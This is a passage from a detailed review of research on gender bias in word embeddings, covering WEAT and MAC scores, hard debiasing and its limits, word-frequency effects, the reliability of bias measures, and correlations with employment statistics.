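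Both the associated and the opposite average rise from 0.55 to 0.60, so the gap between them stays at zero even though every occupation, including "nurse", is now 0.10 nearer to male terms than to female ones. With the actual lists of 12 and 13 occupations, the averages would be 0.602 and 0.598, so this shared lean would make the associated attributes look slightly farther away than the opposite ones.

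WEAT can miss bias in the same way. *The SAME score* (2022) gives the example of "secretary" and "engineer". If both words lean equally toward "he", or both lean equally toward "she", WEAT gives a score of zero. Schröder and colleagues conclude that low WEAT scores do not guarantee low bias.

Averaging each column of the table, instead of each diagonal, makes the lean easy to see. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chart an estimate for each gendered term, so a large shared lean would appear as shorter distances for all the male terms in both categories. They do not discuss this comparison.

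Whether a shared lean refutes the argument depends on what "stereotype" means. If it means expecting nurses to be women and managers to be men, an embedding that places both nearer to male words has not learned it, and the conclusion stands. But the embedding may have learned that working people are men by default, which many would also call a stereotype. Either way, the equal averages don't show that the embedding treats the genders alike.

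### Evidence that words about people lean toward men

Philosophers and linguists have long argued that people treat men as the default human beings. Bailey and colleagues tested whether this tendency appears in word vectors. Their main vectors came from fastText, a method related to word2vec. In the first study, they compared 30 general words for people with words for men and words for women. Six raters who did not know the hypothesis judged how well each word fitted its list.

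The other studies used traits and verbs. Bailey and colleagues then preregistered their hypotheses and methods and repeated all the comparisons with GloVe vectors. The table shows how much more similar the words were to words for men than to words for women. The numbers in brackets are the same differences in standard deviations.

| Words compared | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words for people | 0.017 (0.47) | 0.04 (0.67) |
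| 538 traits from personality research | 0.013 (0.29) | 0.02 (0.26) |
| 178 traits from research on stereotypes | 0.009 (0.19) | 0.02 (0.28) |
| 252 verbs | 0.011 (0.26) | 0.02 (0.40) |

All eight differences were statistically significant and favoured men. They are small, but not compared with the effect of the stereotypes. In the fastText vectors, the general lean toward men was at least as large as the gap between associated and opposite words, which was below 0.01 for both traits and verbs.

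The *Supplementary online materials* to the article give the averages for a real version of the two-by-two table. These are the GloVe distances for the 178 traits:

| | Words for men | Words for women |
|---|---|---|
| Traits stereotyped as male | 0.84 (associated) | 0.87 (opposite) |
| Traits stereotyped as female | 0.83 (opposite) | 0.84 (associated) |

The associated average is 0.84 and the opposite average is 0.85, a gap of 0.01, while the columns differ by 0.02. Even the traits stereotyped as female are slightly nearer to words for men, although the published averages are given to only two decimal places.

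In the table, words for women are 0.03 nearer to female traits than to male ones, whereas words for men are about equally near to both. Bailey and colleagues had predicted this. If "person" mostly means "man", words for men should occur in the same contexts as any trait a person can have, and words for women mainly in the contexts of traits specific to women. The WEAT scores for the traits and verbs in the fastText vectors were between 0.57 and 0.67, but, as with careers and family, they don't show that the stereotype is one-sided.

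None of these studies measured the lean of occupations, and Bailey and colleagues removed occupation nouns from one of the trait lists. Since occupations are words for people, a similar lean would not be surprising, but someone would have to check for it in each of the three embeddings.

### Generic "man" and male authors

English speakers use "he" and "man" for people in general, and this grammatical convention could place these words close to "person". Bailey and colleagues therefore removed "he", "him", "his", "himself", "man" and a few variants, along with their female counterparts, and repeated the analysis. For words for people, the difference fell only from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations in fastText, and it rose from 0.67 to 0.76 in GloVe. The results for traits and verbs also remained significant.

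This reply is good but incomplete, because "men" and "guys" stayed on the list and both can refer to mixed groups. Bailey and colleagues also accept that generic masculine words may help cause the bias by leading speakers to think that men can stand for everyone. They propose comparing English with languages that mark gender more often or not at all.

The result does not depend on a few odd words, since leaving out one word at a time changed it little. When Bailey and colleagues shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the gendered words 10,000 times, a difference as large as the real one was very rare (p < 0.001).

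The lean might also arise because men wrote most of the text. Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, which they presumed had an even higher share of male authors, and found about the same lean. If men's writing alone were responsible, the lean should have been stronger there. But they did not know the authors' genders in either corpus, and biomedical text differs from web text in many other ways.

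In *Word embeddings are biased. But whose bias are they reflecting?*, Petreski and Hashim (2022) measured how far 37,645 people's word-association responses were from their cue words in the Google News embedding. The average distance was 0.2588 for men and 0.2620 for women. They concluded that the embedding mainly reflects men's view of the world, but the difference is only about 6% of the standard deviation among participants. The figures are also hard to believe. A distance of 0.26 is a similarity of 0.74, which would make free associations nearly as similar to their cues as "man" is to "woman" in the same embedding (0.77). If the figures are really similarities, the women's responses were closer to the cues than the men's.

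### Gender associations across the vocabulary

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for a general lean in the whole vocabulary. They used a version of WEAT that scores one word at a time:

score(w) = (average similarity of w to female terms − average similarity of w to male terms) / (standard deviation of w's similarities to all the terms)

Each gender had eight terms, including "she" and "her" for female and "he" and "his" for male. The table shows how many of the most frequent words were closer to the male terms than to the female terms.

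| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 (93%) | 83 (83%) |
| 1,000 | 774 (77%) | 651 (65%) |
| 10,000 | 6,497 (65%) | 5,764 (58%) |
| 100,000 | 54,967 (55%) | 56,603 (57%) |

These counts include words that are only slightly associated with either gender. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, only 215 had a score of at least 0.5 in either direction, 178 of them on the male side and 37 on the female side. Still, the imbalance is considerable. If the scores follow a bell curve, having 77% of them on one side of zero means that the average is about 0.7 standard deviations from zero, compared with only about 0.1 for the 100,000 most frequent words in GloVe.

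Caliskan and colleagues also compared the parts of speech of the 10,000 most frequent words leaning toward each gender. In GloVe, the female group had more adjectives (857 against 495) and adverbs (133 against 45). They interpret this as a sign that writers describe women more because writers do not treat women as the default. In fastText, the difference in adjectives was much smaller (570 against 524). The evidence linking men with verbs is mixed, since the male group had more verbs in fastText (613 against 482) but fewer in GloVe (594 against 769).

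A program sorted the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a clear lean toward each gender into 11 clusters by meaning. The female clusters included beauty, cooking, fashion and two clusters of sexual content. The male ones included engineering, sports, religion and war. Of 965 words related to large technology companies, 62% leaned male. Words that people rate as expressing dominance also leaned male, but only weakly, with a correlation between dominance and female lean of −0.20 in GloVe and −0.07 in fastText.

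Caliskan and colleagues see the counts as direct evidence of a masculine default in online English, but there is a serious objection to this, at least for the frequency pattern. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) used the same 16 gendered terms and found the same link between frequency and gender in vectors trained on Wikipedia. They then randomly shuffled all the words in the corpus, which destroys every context but leaves each word's frequency unchanged, and trained new vectors. Frequent words still leaned male, and in GloVe rare words still leaned female.

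The likely cause is that male terms are more common. In Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. They regard this imbalance as a bias in its own right, but one that researchers can measure by counting words. The imbalance doesn't show that writers use "he" and "she" in different contexts.

Shuffled text can't explain why cooking words and war words lean toward opposite genders, so the clusters are better evidence of learned associations than the total counts. A general lean also isn't universal. In Google News, Zhang and colleagues found an average lean of almost zero for frequent words, and Valentini and colleagues found a large male lean only among the 100 most frequent words.

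### Frequency and the lean of occupations

Bailey and colleagues also considered frequency. They ranked their gendered words by how common they were and found no significant difference between the male and female lists. They added that if the female words were rarer, the vectors for those words would only be noisier, and noise could explain the result only if it pointed in one direction. The shuffled corpora show that frequency can have such a directional effect. Comparing ranks is also a weak check because it doesn't measure how much more common "he" is than "she". But pronouns make up a small part of these lists, and the lean persisted without "he" and "she".

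*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* tested the effect of pronoun frequency by deleting sentences that contain "he" from Wikipedia. With fastText, words of every frequency leaned more toward "she" as "he" became rarer, until all of them leaned female. A researcher who looked at only one occupation in that embedding could easily mistake this general lean for a bias specific to that occupation.

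Comparing similarity to associated attributes with similarity to opposite attributes avoids this mistake, because a shift toward one gender that affects all occupations equally cancels out, whether it is real or caused by word frequency. GloVe is a harder case because the shift depends on how frequent the occupation word is. Common words move toward the more common pronoun and rare words toward the rarer one. The male list contains common words such as "doctor", "officer" and "manager", and the female list contains rarer ones such as "hairdresser", "stylist" and "homemaker". Because "he" is more common than "she", frequency alone could produce a gap that looks like the stereotype.

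## Stereotypes in the similarities among words not marked for gender

Stereotypes can also appear in the similarities among words that do not state gender, where distances to "she" and "he" may not reveal them. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", although receptionists have no obvious reason to prefer one sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this may be because "receptionist" and "softball" both lean female, and they call such a link indirect bias. They point out that it would remain even if someone deleted "she", "he" and every other gendered word from the embedding, which would leave no distances to gendered terms to compare.

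### How much of a similarity comes from gender

Two words that lean the same way can be similar for good reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close anyway. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore calculate how much of a similarity disappears when both words lose their component along the gender direction g. For two words w and v, with vectors of length 1,

w⊥ = w − (w · g)g

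gender share(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ × ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

The fraction in square brackets is the cosine similarity of the two words after the removal. The table gives the share for some of the occupations that lie farthest toward one sport or the other.

| Occupation | Nearer to | Gender share of the similarity |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | softball | −1% |
| bookkeeper | softball | 20% |
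| registered nurse | softball | 29% |
| waitress | softball | 35% |
| receptionist | softball | 67% |
| footballer | football | 2% |
| businessman | football | 31% |
| maestro | football | 42% |

The shares for "pitcher" and "footballer" are close to zero, as they should be, because these people play the sport in question.

A large share does not imply a large effect, however. Suppose that one word has a component of −0.3 along the gender direction and another has −0.2, which are both strong leans. The effect of removing these components depends on how similar the words were to begin with:

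| Similarity before | Similarity after | Gender share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 6% |

Removing the gender component separates pairs of words that were barely related, such as a job and a sport, but leaves close words close. The formula also attributes to gender only what lies along a single direction. Once that component is removed from every word, the gender share is zero for every pair, regardless of how the words are arranged.

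### Hard debiasing

If a stereotype consisted only of unequal distances to gendered terms, making the distances equal would remove it. Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in the same paper, deliberately equalizes these distances, so it can be used to test this idea.

Once the program has the gender direction, it neutralises every word that is not gendered by meaning, by subtracting the word's component along that direction and stretching the vector back to length 1:

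new w = w⊥ / ‖w⊥‖

To decide which words to leave alone, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions. They then trained a classifier on these to find others, and ended up with 6,449 gendered words among the 3 million in the embedding.

Neutralising is not enough, because "he" and "she" also differ in ways other than gender. The last step therefore equalises each pair of gendered words. Let ν be the average of the two vectors without its component along g. The program replaces the two words with

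ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × g

The new vectors have length 1 and differ only along the gender direction. A neutralised word has no component in that direction, so its similarity to both vectors is w · ν. In an invented example, each word has three numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction, with positive numbers for male.

| Stage | nurse | he | she | Distance from "nurse" to "he" | Distance from "nurse" to "she" |
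|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−0.28, 0.58, 0.77) | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| "Nurse" neutralised | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Pair equalised | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | (0.47, 0.88, 0) | (−0.47, 0.88, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The equality is exact only for the pairs the program equalises. Equalising also removes whatever set "grandfather" apart from "grandmother", including its use as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer a milder version, soft debiasing, which keeps the vectors closer to the originals but gives up some of the equality.

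Hard debiasing removed many visible stereotypes. Among the 150 analogies the program generated for "she" and "he", the share that most of ten raters found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

The effect on indirect bias was less clear. "Infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations nearest the softball end, but "bookkeeper" only moved from second place to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the change promising but concede that they have no ground truth for how much of the link between an occupation and softball is due to gender.

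### What remained after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender bias that remained in two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after hard debiasing. The other was GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), which Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018 with a method that pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus.

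For most tests, they removed gendered words from the vocabulary, which left 26,189 words for Google News and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They defined a word's original lean as its component along the direction from "she" to "he" before debiasing.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
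| Neighbours, correlation with original lean | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours of professions, correlation with original lean | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classification, accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

In the clustering test, a program used only word vectors to sort 1,000 words into two groups. The words were the 500 that had leaned most toward male and the 500 that had leaned most toward female before debiasing. After hard debiasing, the grouping still matched the original leanings for 925 of the words, compared with about 500 expected from a random split.

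The neighbour test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but Gonen and Goldberg expect it to remain close to words such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correlations in the table show that, after debiasing, words that had leaned male still tended to have neighbours that had too. The correlation weakened noticeably for the professions in Google News, where the original lean accounted for 56% of the variation in the number of male neighbours before debiasing and 37% after. In GloVe, the figure fell only from 67% to 63%.

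The classification test used the 2,500 words that originally leaned most toward each gender. A classifier trained on 1,000 of these 5,000 words then labelled the other 4,000. With the hard-debiased vectors, it labelled about 3,555 correctly. It made about six times as many errors as with the original vectors, but still did far better than guessing.

Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT-style association tests. They used first names, such as "Amy" and "John", because the debiasing methods deal well with words such as "girl" and "brother".

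| Words compared with female and male names | p-value, Google News hard-debiased | p-value, GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Family and career | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Arts and mathematics | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Arts and science | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

All six associations were still statistically significant, though one only barely. These results are weaker evidence than the others. Gonen and Goldberg give no p-values for the original embeddings, and even if they did, p-values would not show how much the associations had shrunk. First names also signal gender, so the tests are not limited to words unmarked for gender.

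Gonen and Goldberg explain that the groups survive because most pairs of words keep nearly the same similarity. This follows from the arithmetic above. Two typical occupations, each with a component of 0.08 along the gender direction and a similarity of 0.60, have a similarity of 0.597 after the removal. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They consider the remaining links the more serious problem in practice. A program trained on past hiring decisions could favour men because of male-stereotyped words in their CVs, even if the word "he" never appeared.

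### Are the clusters stereotypes?

The results refute the idea that equal distances erase everything connected with gender. Whether what remains is a stereotype is harder to say.

The clustering test used only the words with the strongest male or female bias, about 4% of the Google News vocabulary. The most female words included "petite", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which is gendered by meaning and should not have been on the list. The most male words included "rookie", "burly" and "training camp". Although these words cluster by gender, less extreme words such as "clerk" or "manager" may not. The classification test included less extreme words, covering about a fifth of the vocabulary, and the test of professions did not select for extreme words at all. The selection of extreme words therefore weakens the clustering result more than the others.

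The groups may also reflect topics. "Teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery" are words from sports reports, and a program would group them even if women and men played and watched sport equally. *The SAME score* raises this possibility for occupations, since types of occupation may happen to line up with gender stereotypes. The paper adds that incomplete debiasing could also explain the results, and does not count them as evidence against cosine-based measures.

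Even for a single pair of words, it can be hard to tell whether they are close because of a shared topic or a stereotype. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, report that the second nearest neighbour of "schoolteacher" in GloVe is "homemaker" and the eighth is "waitress". They call such closeness "illicit". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) includes a plot in which "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper" are still among the neighbours of "nurse" after hard debiasing, and treats them as traces of bias. But schoolteachers and nurses both look after people for a living, so some closeness would be reasonable even without stereotypes. In the same plot, Kumar and colleagues' own method, which pushes suspicious neighbours apart, surrounds "nurse" with words that have little to do with nursing.

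A third difficulty is that the clustering test has no clear target. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), which repeated the test in Dutch, takes 50% accuracy as the ideal. In three of its four embeddings, accuracy was 99.9% or 100% both before and after hard debiasing. In the fourth, a fastText embedding, it was 61.1% before and 60.5% after. That embedding was close to 50% even before debiasing, although the test used the words that leaned most toward each gender. The clustering had evidently split the words by something other than gender.

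In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell argue that nobody knows how spread out these words should be in an unbiased embedding, because a word's ordinary meaning is sometimes enough to predict its stereotype. If they are right, 50% is the wrong target, and we can't tell how much of a score of 85.6% comes from bias and how much from meaning.

*MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) gives another reason for caution. Its method beat earlier ones by a wide margin on Gonen and Goldberg's measures, but by much less when a program had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The paper infers that gender bias also takes forms that clustering misses. It is equally possible that much of the clustering was never bias.

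### A test without gendered words

George and her co-authors proposed to test for specific stereotypes instead. Their example is "handsome engineer". Suppose that "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and that writers describe male engineers as handsome three times as often as female ones. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, the rate at which "handsome" occurs with it would change by a factor of

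(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

A seventh of the co-occurrences between "handsome" and "engineer" therefore arise because more of the engineers are men than women, and these co-occurrences remain in the text even where no "he" is nearby.

To look for such links, they ran WEAT with adjectives from research on stereotypes in place of gendered terms. The feminine adjectives included "affectionate", "sentimental" and "fussy", and the masculine ones included "handsome", "tough" and "arrogant". They compared these adjectives with school subjects, and with the ten professions with the highest share of women and the ten with the highest share of men.

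They trained GloVe vectors on web text ten times without treatment and ten times after each of two treatments. The first treatment, counterfactual data substitution, swaps gendered words in the corpus to balance the associations. The second, which they developed, corrects the co-occurrence counts using a calculation like the one above. The table gives the median WEAT scores.

| Association tested | Untreated | Gendered words swapped | Counts corrected |
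|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, with gendered terms | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Science and arts, with gendered terms | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics and arts, with adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts, with adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Professions, with adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

Swapping reversed the link between school subjects and gendered terms, but barely changed the link between school subjects and stereotyped adjectives. A researcher who measured only distances to "she" and "he" would have seen the stereotype disappear and even turn around. (Swapping did not remove every direct link, since the association of first names with career and home only fell from 1.77 to 1.60.)

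This test avoids two of the objections to clustering. The words come from research on people and from employment statistics, so nobody chose them for their extreme positions in the embedding. The test also looks for a particular stereotype, whereas clustering picks up any grouping.

The evidence is weaker against the objection that the scores reflect topics rather than gender. "Sentimental" and "emotional" describe poems and plays better than they describe algebra, whatever the writer's gender. The scores for school subjects could be high for that reason alone, which would also explain why swapping "he" and "she" did not lower them. The test with professions is better, but "strong" could be linked to "carpenter" simply because carpenters need to be strong. George and her co-authors accept that a single link of this kind may have nothing to do with gender, and regard only the overall pattern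 as undesirable. For the same reason, it is not obvious that an unbiased embedding should score zero.

They also ran a test with 20 invented adjectives and 20 invented nouns, so that ordinary meaning couldn't affect the result. Half of each were "feminine" and half "masculine". They added 32,000 sentences of the form "she is a [adjective] [noun]" to 3 million real ones. Each adjective-noun pair of the same gender occurred 100 times, 90 of them with the matching pronoun. Each mixed pair occurred 60 times, half with "he" and half with "she".

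Whether the adjective is feminine or masculine, 75% of the nouns are feminine in the sentences with "she" and 75% are masculine in the sentences with "he". Adjectives and nouns of the same type therefore occur together more often only because both tend to occur with the same pronoun. The median WEAT score between the adjectives and the nouns was still 1.998, almost the maximum of 2.

Gender alone can thus create a strong link between words not marked for gender, at least when the pattern is this concentrated. In the untreated vectors, the invented words were linked just as strongly to gendered terms, so this result does not separate the two kinds of bias. Correcting the counts partly separated them, lowering the links with gendered terms to 0.91 for adjectives and 0.83 for nouns, while the link between adjectives and nouns stayed at 1.41.

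### Debiasing the Reddit embedding

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined the Reddit embedding after Manzini and colleagues had applied hard debiasing to it. The small differences between the associated and opposite averages had become smaller, but the two averages had mostly shifted together, with little change in their relative positions. "Hers" was the only gendered term for which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak noticed a major difference.

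They also counted again how many similarities lay inside the band around zero that they had derived from the MAC score.

| Category | Inside the band before | Inside the band after |
|---|---|---|
| Associated attributes | 47% | 51% |
| Opposite attributes | 53% | 51% |
| Human control words | 87% | 92% |
| Neutral control words | 96% | 96% |

The gap of six percentage points between associated and opposite attributes closed, as expected when words are no longer closer to one gender than the other. Little else changed, and the occupations were still much closer to gendered terms than the control words were.

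Manzini and colleagues reported a clearer success. The MAC score for gender rose from 0.623 to 0.700 after hard debiasing and to 0.747 after soft debiasing, and they took each rise as a reduction in bias. But MAC doesn't measure differences between the genders, so removing the words' leans toward one gender should leave the score about the same. The rise of 0.077 after hard debiasing means that the occupations moved away from both male and female terms, possibly because the debiasing removed more than one direction. The higher score for soft debiasing is also suspicious, since Bolukbasi and colleagues had found it less effective than hard debiasing against stereotyped analogies.

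The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If the average similarity fell from 0.377 to 0.300, more than half of the similarities should now lie below 0.377. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 65% would, not 51%. A band recalculated from the new MAC score would explain the 51%. But for religion, the recalculated band would be less than half as wide as before, and the share of attributes inside the band rose to 63%, which suggests that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak kept the old band.

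Manzini and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test and conceded that removing the bias component did not get rid of what they call "cluster bias". Removing a larger subspace weakened the correlation between a word's original bias and its neighbours.

### Later studies of debiasing

In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tried hard debiasing on six sets of vectors that companies might use. These included GloVe, the Google News vectors and vectors from newer models such as BERT and GPT-2. They removed a direction for gender and then directions for age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another.

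Their WEAT tests found no significant association of gender with work and family, or with seniority, in any of the six sets. Yet a classifier that used only a word's five nearest neighbours recovered the original gender lean from the debiased GloVe vectors with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was above 77% for all six characteristics in all six sets of vectors. The classified words were the 5,000 most extreme, so the objections about extreme words and topics apply here too.

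Debiasing also did little to reduce bias in analogies about gender, with the six sets together giving 15 biased answers before it and 14 after. Wrong answers became more common for every set. After debiasing, GPT-2 completed every analogy from "man" to "woman" with "uncle". Because Dwyer and colleagues removed six directions in sequence, the increase in errors can't be attributed to gender debiasing alone.

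Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) asked in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* whether removing more directions would help. They computed the differences between the vectors of gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, and ranked the directions along which these differences vary. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. The last two figures mean less than they seem to, because a set of difference vectors can't vary along more directions than it has vectors.

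Removing the first direction brought the average component of neutral words along the gender direction almost to zero. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more directions were removed, and no single direction had a strong effect on it. Meanwhile, the vectors moved farther from their original positions, and words lost more of their original neighbours.

Kresin and colleagues conclude that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. This agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's account but is a different finding. When one side of a WEAT test consists of gendered terms, any score that remains after the first direction is removed is still a difference in similarity to those terms, one that lay outside that direction. Hard debiasing avoids part of this problem by equalising the gendered pairs, but the groups of stereotyped words still persist.

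## Sensitivity to word choice, and links to people and applications

Whether an occupation leans male or female in an embedding can depend on which two gendered words a researcher compares it with, and even on whether the occupation's name is singular or plural. The 2024 study also relies on particular word lists, so its results might change with other words. It also matters whether the distances correspond to anything outside the embedding, such as who does which job or how a program that uses the vectors behaves.

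### Changing the gender pair or the form of a word

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with ten gender pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "mother" and "father". They used three measures: the difference between an occupation's cosine similarities to the female and male words, a version of this difference that keeps vector lengths, and a count of how many of the occupation's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. In the table, an agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

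| Measure | Agreement among the ten pairs on which way an occupation leans | Changes of pair that move the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender difference | 0.45 | 69% |
| Version that keeps lengths | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbour count | 0.29 | 71% |

With either of the first two measures, only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way for all ten word pairs. By the second measure, "surgeon" leaned male with the pair "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man".

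Such reversals are likely because the difference vectors of the ten pairs are about 60 degrees apart on average. A word vector pointing in a random direction would lie on the same side of two directions that far apart two-thirds of the time, which gives an agreement of 0.33. The agreement for the occupations is only somewhat higher, at 0.45.

The form of the occupation word also matters. Averaged over the ten pairs, agreement between the singular and the plural was 0.46. It was 0.58 when the researchers capitalised the first letter and 0.29 when they capitalised the whole word. Measured against "she" and "he", "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female. Some of this may reflect real differences in use, since a capitalised "Professor" often comes before one person's name and words in full capitals often come from headlines. But few people would say they think of a surgeon as male and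 of surgeons as female.

Capitalising the gender pair instead gave agreement of 0.65 for "she" and "he" but only 0.03 for "gal" and "guy", perhaps because "Guy" is also a first name.

Zhang and colleagues also tested words whose gender they knew or could take from research on stereotypes. For 26 animal names, such as "lioness" and "rooster", the agreement between the gender difference and the expected gender was 0.42. This test is a little unfair, because the list counts "duck" and "goose" as female and "dog" and "lion" as male, although people use these words for either sex. For 58 words based on a 1970s inventory of masculine and feminine traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", the agreement was only 0.17. For these trait words, agreement was 0.45 with the pair "mother" and "father" but 0.07 with "woman" and "man", so a researcher who used only one pair could find a moderate stereotype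 or almost none.

### Which scores are reliable

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, applied methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on two Reddit forums and on Wikipedia articles. They repeated the training 32 times for each combination, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and the same three measures.

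The random seed made little difference. Most words and most gender pairs had a reliability above 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Rare words were less reliable, but few of them were very unreliable. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the whole vocabulary fell below 0.5, compared with 0.01% of the 10,000 common words on another list.

The gender pairs were also mostly consistent with one another, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The explanation lies in the statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which describes the reliability of an average and not of its parts. If all the pairs' scores vary equally,

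alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of gender pairs and r is the average correlation between their scores. Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough to reach it, so the average can be steady while single pairs disagree a great deal.

This is fairly reassuring for the 2024 study, which averages over seven pairs. If the pairs' scores correlate at 0.5, roughly as expected when their difference vectors are 60 degrees apart, alpha is 0.88. The overall averages should then be much more stable than results for single terms such as "hers". But averaging can't remove an error that all seven pairs share.

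Du and colleagues found less consistency among the three scoring rules. It was low for most words, and they concluded that the rules may capture different aspects of bias. Yet the scores from any two rules correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92. These findings are compatible because the consistency figure for a word such as "nurse" depends on whether its scores under each rule change in the same way when the gender pair changes. Two rules can therefore give similar rankings of which words lean most, but different results for which pair makes "nurse" lean most.

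The training method explained 43% of the variation in this consistency, and the corpus explained only 3%. Consistency among the words for a topic depended more on the corpus. For example, the mathematics words gave similar scores in vectors trained on a science forum, but often gave different scores in vectors trained on a history forum.

### How frequency alone moves the scores

Word frequency can cause an error that several gender pairs share. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* describes an experiment that deleted sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia, reducing the word from about 11.7 million occurrences to 10,000 in three steps. The count for "she" barely changed, staying above 3 million. Because the program chose the sentences at random, the contexts that remained were a fair sample of the originals.

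In GloVe, the changes were large enough to reverse how familiar words ranked by gender. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" looked more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". In skip-gram vectors, the effect was mostly limited to frequent words.

In vectors trained on shuffled text, the two directions of greatest variation closely followed word frequency. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings tested. Experiments with "african" and "european", and with "rich" and "poor", showed much the same distortions as the gender experiments.

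In the most extreme case, "she" was about 330 times as common as "he", whereas in the original Wikipedia "he" is about three times as common as "she". The distortion within a single embedding trained on ordinary text should therefore be milder. The distortion is a more serious problem when comparing embeddings from different decades or countries, where the ratio of "he" to "she" may differ along with the stereotypes.

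### Women's share of occupations

Despite this instability, gender differences can closely track facts about society. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared GloVe vectors trained on web text with American employment statistics. For 50 occupations, the word's gender association correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job. For 50 first names shared by men and women, it correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who are women. Later researchers found lower correlations, roughly 0.55 to 0.7, for other occupations and corpora.

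These figures are compatible with nearly equal distances to associated and opposite attributes. A correlation ignores scale, so dividing every gender difference by ten would leave it at 0.90 but nearly eliminate the gap between the average distances. The high correlation makes it less likely that the occupations in that embedding lean in random directions and cancel out. Their leans are mostly systematic and may simply be small.

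The correlation also does not show whether the vectors contain a stereotype or a fairly accurate record of who does which job. The distinction may matter little for a search program that ranks candidates, because either could lead it to rank a woman lower on a list of programmers.

### Gender gaps between countries

Some researchers use the vectors to study society itself. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained separate word2vec vectors on English-language tweets from 99 countries and from the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. (A copy posted online in January 2026 can make the study look new, but it first appeared at a workshop in 2019, and the tweets are from 2018.)

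For each place, they averaged the positions of a themed list of words along the direction from male to female terms, then compared these averages with official statistics on gaps between women and men. The table gives some of the strongest results as R², the share of the variation between places that the word list accounts for.

| Words | Statistic | R² | Where the words lean more female |
|---|---|---|---|
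| Government | Political empowerment, by country | 0.28 | the gap is smaller |
| Community and society | Economic participation, by country | 0.33 | the gap is larger |
| Illness | Healthy life expectancy, by country | 0.31 | the gap is larger |
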